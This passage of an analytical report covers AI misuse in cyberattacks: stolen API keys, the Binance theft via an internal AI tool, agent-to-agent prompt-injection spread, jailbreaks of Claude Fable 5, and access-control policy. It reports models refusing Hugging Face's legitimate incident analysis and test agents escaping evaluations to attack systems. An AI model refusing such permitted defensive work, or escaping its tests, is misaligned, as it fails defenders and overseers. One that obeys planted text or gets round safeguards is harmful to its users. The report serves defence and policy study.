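There is less evidence about personal agents such as OpenClaw, which people run themselves and connect to their own accounts. Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw among the methods of opportunistic criminals, and says that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates looked for exposed access tokens in agents their victims had set up. But it describes no case of an OpenClaw owner losing anything. This is good evidence that criminals consider such agents worth attacking, but it shows very little about how much harm these attacks have done.

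### Stolen keys and who pays for an attack

An AI access key identifies which customer to charge for a request. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole such keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service, continued an attack on a non-profit and worked on a shop for stolen payment cards. The activist who targeted 42 political and media organisations used stolen keys throughout the month-long campaign.

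According to Anthropic, criminals can sell a stolen API key, use it for free computing, or hide their activity behind the owner's account. Agents get further in an attack with a larger token budget, and a stolen key makes the owner pay for those tokens.

Using someone else's key disguises an attacker because the requests appear to come from an established customer. The activist's software found keys that people had accidentally published and switched between them, so its requests were mixed with the owners' own. If the provider bans an account, it cuts off the victim, and the attacker can switch to another key.

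These cases count as misuse because the agent that did the harm belonged to the criminal, but they don't fit the earlier categories neatly because the activity is recorded under another company's name. Anthropic can be fairly sure how attackers used the keys, because it processed the requests. It says the keys came from customers' systems and that nobody broke into Anthropic's, but only the customers' records could fully confirm this.

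### The Binance theft

The attack on Binance began about five months before the theft. In June 2026 an engineer on the team that manages the exchange's cryptocurrency wallets searched for a developer tool and downloaded a tampered copy. The attackers had placed the copy in an advertisement, so it appeared above the real tool in the search results, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.

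They next approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that someone posing as a project director at an invented company contacted the engineer in September. After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

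On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five internet-connected wallets. They then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

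Binance learned that something was wrong from an internal alert about large transfers. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer, and staff had to devise new procedures to cancel the permissions the attackers had obtained. The last unauthorised transfer took place almost four hours after the first. By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance has promised to cover customers' losses. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) reports a seizure announced later that month, which may overlap with the $2.85 billion. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies the accusation.

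Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new part of the attack was its use of Binance's AI tool. "It is not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did," Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The attack also involved a poisoned tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which, in Segal's view, required an AI model.

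That is persuasive about what the attack required, but it doesn't show that the attackers didn't use AI. They could have used a model to write the malware or prepare the interviews, and Binance would probably have no record of it. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI is helping the people behind such thefts. His claim is about the whole industry and doesn't identify any step at Binance that depended on AI.

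Segal also calls this the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools. That is right if size is measured in money, but the Nx attack raised the same question 14 months earlier.

Neither Constantin nor The Korea Times describes what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have used the engineer's login to request things the engineer was allowed to request, or they may have planted text that misled the tool. Narrower permissions for the tool could have stopped misuse of the login. To guard against planted text, Binance would also need to keep untrusted text from directing the tool's actions. It is unclear whether the tool gave the attackers access they could not otherwise have obtained or only saved them time.

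The size of the theft is well established, but what is known about how it happened comes mainly from Binance's initial report on its own failure. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the exchange has hired three outside firms to review its security. Their findings could settle how the theft happened if Binance publishes them.

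### What agents change in a familiar attack

Agents gather credentials in one place. A person might keep the passwords for email, code and cloud services separate, but an agent that works across all three needs access to them all. A gateway like LiteLLM brings credentials together by design, and one successful attack on the evaluation sandbox exposed keys from several providers.

An agent's actions also look legitimate, because the agent is authorized to use the system. Attackers have long used victims' own administrative software for this reason, which security specialists call "living off the land". A victim's agent can also work out how to achieve a general goal, as GTG-50014's own agents did. The Nx attacker tried to use this ability with poor results, but the attackers who reached Binance's wallet developers may have had more success.

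The third possible change is that attacks spread from one agent to another. None of these cases involved a hijacked agent passing planted instructions to a second victim's agent. AISI's test agents did reuse what earlier agents had left for them, but the attacks on real users spread from one victim to the next mostly through stolen credentials.

Planted text could spread on its own if each hijacked agent caused, on average, more than one further hijacking. Suppose each hijacked agent passes the text to 20 others. If each of those has a 1% chance of obeying it, one hijacking causes 0.2 more on average, and the chain dies out after an average of about 1.25 hijackings in total. At 6%, each hijacking causes 1.2 more on average, and the number keeps growing until the attack runs out of new agents or somebody intervenes. With 20 recipients, the threshold is 5%. The best models' average rates are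 mostly below that, but the average may understate the risk, because a text that has already hijacked one agent is more likely than most to work on others with the same model and harness.

### Do ordinary failures explain the losses?

Most of these attacks depended on a mistake that security specialists had warned about for years, such as a password in public code or a permission broader than the job required. One could argue that companies should therefore fix those mistakes first and worry less about agents. One way to test this argument is to ask what would have happened if the victims had not had AI tools.

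| Case | Known damage | Would it have happened without the victim's AI tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Nx packages | Over 2,000 credentials, 6,700 private repositories | Almost all of it |
| Fake AI tools | Stolen logins, number unknown | Probably, with different bait |
| Evaluation sandbox | Live keys from several AI providers | Probably not in this way |
| Key used for three weeks | A break-in at a retail chain, among others | Probably, with a key from elsewhere |
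| Binance | About $6.3 billion | Unknown |

The answers are judgements, but they support the argument in three of the five cases. The answer is unknown for the Binance case, which involved more money than the others.

An attack with many steps can also fail at any of them. If the second Binance engineer had opened the coding test on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards), as Segal recommends, the attackers might never have reached the AI tool. If the AI tool had not had access to the wallet developers' systems, the malware might have been much less useful to them. So an ordinary failure can be necessary for a theft without fully explaining it.

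The argument is stronger as advice about what to fix now than as a forecast, because the AI search in the Nx attack failed partly for reasons that may not last. In August 2025, half the victims had no suitable AI tool, and some of the rest had one that wasn't working.

### Why victims stay silent or never find out

Wiz told more than 50 large organisations that the Nx attack had affected them, and most had not known. The stolen data had appeared under employees' personal GitHub accounts, where their employers weren't looking. Nx had posted warnings there too, but these also didn't reach the right people.

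People whose AI keys are stolen may notice only a larger bill. Victims of an accident usually find out much sooner, because software stops working when its database is deleted, for example. This probably explains part of why the public record contains more accidents than attacks.

Segal points out that employees may also keep quiet about a suspected fake job interview, because reporting it means admitting to their employer that they were looking for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

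Even when a case becomes public, AI's role in it can be hard to establish. Companies have little reason to explain how an attacker used their internal tools, and Anthropic does not name the customers whose keys criminals stole.

Publicity can also exaggerate AI's role in the cases that do come out. Gooding and colleagues put the abuse of AI tools in their headline the day after the Nx attack, before Wiz published its count of fewer than 100 credentials. Their employer, Socket, also advertised that its AI scanner had caught the malware.

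## Safeguards and access rules against misuse

A criminal with a stolen API key can send the same requests as the key's owner. AI companies therefore filter requests, monitor accounts, check users' identities and delay some releases. These measures make the strongest commercial models harder to misuse, but they also block some defenders. They don't apply to open-weight models, which trail the leading ones by a few months.

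### One request, two purposes

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. If OpenAI has vetted the user, the same model responds to the same request by writing the exploit, which a defender can use to check that a patch works.

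Anthropic sorts security work into four categories for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, and work on the web shop's order page could fall into all four. Repairing a known flaw is benign. Finding the flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could also find it. Writing an exploit is high-risk, and copying customers' records to an outside machine is prohibited. The classifiers are meant to block high-risk and prohibited work whoever asks, so an honest developer might get help with the repair but not with a test attack to confirm that the repair works.

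### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. This stops some attacks. Claude refused almost a quarter of the Nx attacker's requests, for example, but GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals with a cover story.

A cyber classifier is separate from the model, so a user who persuades the model to help can still be blocked. SC Media describes two stages in Fable 5's safeguards. One screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the other is a further classifier. When they block a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It calls this a "safety margin".

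Before Fable 5's release, testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models up to August 2026. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about two months, and the safeguards may have diverted attackers to older Claude models, which were still available and had weaker filters.

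Expert testers have defeated safeguards on leading models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It then trained a classifier that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The later Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic says it still blocks requests more readily than Opus 5.

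Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a five-level scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends partly on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, a jailbreak becomes less serious once an open-weight model can do the same work without one.

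### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would produce these results:

| Requests | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter blocks 10,098 requests, of which 9,999, or about 99%, are legitimate. It wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate requests, but legitimate requests are so common that this 1% far outnumbers the malicious ones. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

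A second filter that checks only the requests blocked by the first can reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked. If it were equally accurate and made independent errors, the two together would block about 98 malicious requests and 100 legitimate ones. But the filters are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because both may classify a defender's question about an exploit as dangerous.

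The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are affected. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, and all of those are among the 2% that concern security, it blocks half of all legitimate security requests. Most customers would never notice, but a security team might find the model almost useless. Blocking also affects users differently from a warning that a person reviews, because a blocked user has to find another way to do the work immediately.

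### The refusals during the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 events from an intrusion, but did not yet know that OpenAI's test agents had carried it out. It first tried to analyse the record with commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that analyzing the attack required sending large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code to AI providers' models. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The team used it to do in hours what would usually take days. Because they ran the model on Hugging Face's own machines, none of the stolen credentials in the attack record left the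 company's systems during the analysis.

Blocking this work was an error by Anthropic's own standard, which lists log analysis and incident response as benign. The agents behind the attack faced no such filters. Hugging Face says the episode isn't an argument against safeguards. It advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That is good advice for a technology company, but a small hospital may not have the machines or the staff to follow it.

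### Watching accounts and checking identities

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack split into innocent-looking steps. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it is more likely to catch such an attack. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, which is a drawback for customers with confidential work. Monitoring has led to many bans, but often only after the attacker has done damage, and the number of attackers it misses is unknown.

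Verified access lets people with a legitimate need use models with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes how OpenAI moved in April away from limiting what models can do and towards checking who uses them. By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. The default level had standard safeguards, and the second let vetted defenders analyse malware and test patches with fewer refusals. The third let a smaller group doing authorised test attacks use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be more capable.

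Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
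| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; US government helps with the review |

Individuals must show a government identity document. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team access needs an accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability or similar evidence. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. The rules favour established firms over new ones, and independent researchers can't get the access needed to write exploits. The filters may still block permitted work by approved users.

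Even a two-day wait is long during an attack. GTG-50014 took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours. Organisations need to apply before an attack, because access will probably come too late if they wait until they discover an intruder. Hugging Face gives similar advice about preparing open-weight models.

Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish what they intend to do. An attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting flaws from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Such a person might look like a genuine researcher to a verification team. Criminals can also steal a verified user's login. Anthropic has so far required Defense users to replace their access keys at least every seven days. One stolen key in the ShinyHunters cases worked for about three weeks, which this rule would have cut by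 about two-thirds.

There is little public evidence on how well verification works. To judge this, researchers would need to know how often verified accounts are used in attacks and how many genuine defenders the companies reject.

### Staged release and cyber thresholds

A developer can also give defenders a new model before releasing it to the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that 11 organisations had access that month, while SC Media reported about 200 in June. The difference may reflect the programme's growth or different ways of counting. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave selected defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

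Mozilla's work on Firefox is good evidence that early access can help an organisation fix its software. But Anthropic had to choose who got access, and a small company outside the programme could become a target before it had the same tools. Staged release also relies on the chosen organisations to keep the model secure.

Developers use tests of cyber ability to decide how strict these measures should be. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. This approach puts the greatest burden on users of the strongest models, which seems right if those models add most to what attackers can do.

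A threshold's reliability depends on the test used to measure it, and AISI and Irregular disagreed about GPT-6 Astra partly because they tested it on different targets. The developer also decides whether its own model has reached the threshold, and it may lose customers if it rates the model strictly.

### The US export-control order and the access framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* calls this sharing voluntary, and Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that the order disclaims any power to require licences.

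Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' method. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

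Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. In its tests, weaker models could produce the same exploit, which suggests that the order did little to limit attackers. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. According to an article in Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If so, attackers could have switched to one of those models while defenders waited for Mythos 5.

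OpenAI faced similar pressure. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export-control order turned the framework into licensing in practice, because companies have seen what can happen to a model the government dislikes. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, says it is unclear which models the framework covers or whether developers can share those models with foreign governments.

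In early November the Trump administration declined to produce key documents about the AI testing framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There are good reasons to keep the attack tests secret, but publishing the rules for when a model needs review would do little to help an attacker.

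### Incident reports and the European inquiries

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In August, Tech Policy Press described a federal bill that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents. Reporting rules can help other companies learn about a new problem, but only after somebody notices it. Anthropic found some of its testing incidents months after they happened, too late for a 72-hour warning to help the victims.

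*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act contains relatively little on malicious use of agents. The voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models requires much more, including extensive measures to prevent misuse. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to test such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

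By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The inquiries concern agents that escaped from tests and attacked other systems, rather than criminals who used the companies' products. The Next Web (October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission's new powers may not apply to the incidents that prompted the inquiries.

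### What a few months are worth

Supporters of restricting the strongest models can point out that nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) discusses the principle that developers should withhold a tool if it helps malicious users much more than defenders. A government can also stop a release that a company has commercial reasons to make. Anthropic supports giving governments this power if the law sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical evidence.

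Earlier attempts to restrict hacking tools have worked poorly. In 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added intrusion software to its list. Security researchers objected that the rules would make it harder for them to share vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to apply the rules as first written, and the members later narrowed them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls can't stop the spread of leading AI models either.

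Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in AISI's tests. Restricting a closed model therefore keeps its abilities from most attackers for roughly that long, or longer if the restriction also slows open-weight developers. It might slow those who train their models on the closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic reports one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models. But a rule that applies only to American companies can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it trained itself.

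The delay is more useful if defenders get early access, because they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in a month, while open-source maintainers had repaired only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported by November. Many of those reports were recent, but the contrast suggests that a few months is enough time for a well-staffed company but not for many volunteer projects.

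Delaying a model's public release doesn't extend the time before open-weight models catch up. If defenders get a model two months before the public, and an open-weight model matches it five months after that early access begins, companies outside the early programme have only three months to benefit from it before attackers have an unfiltered equivalent.

The best case for wide release is that no access programme can include every school, shop and hospital that needs to protect itself. Hegelich and colleagues argue that weakening models' security skills deprives defenders of help, and that break-ins usually happen because a system granted too much access. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks opposes limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models do freely. Narrow permissions, reliable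 backups and fast patching also protect against attacks using any model, including those no government can restrict.

But removing the safeguards now would give criminals the strongest models several months earlier, when many known flaws are still unrepaired. In the earlier model of search and repair, attackers gained when both sides searched faster but repairs stayed slow. Investment in resilience takes time to work, while an AI model can reach millions of users in a day.

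With open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, the best choice seems to be early access for as many defenders as companies can verify quickly, followed by public release with filters. A long ban would add little once open-weight models catch up. If the gap shrank to a few weeks, defenders with early access would not have time for most repairs, and the case for wide release would be much stronger. Extra months make no difference for devices that nobody will ever update, which their owners need to replace or disconnect from the internet.
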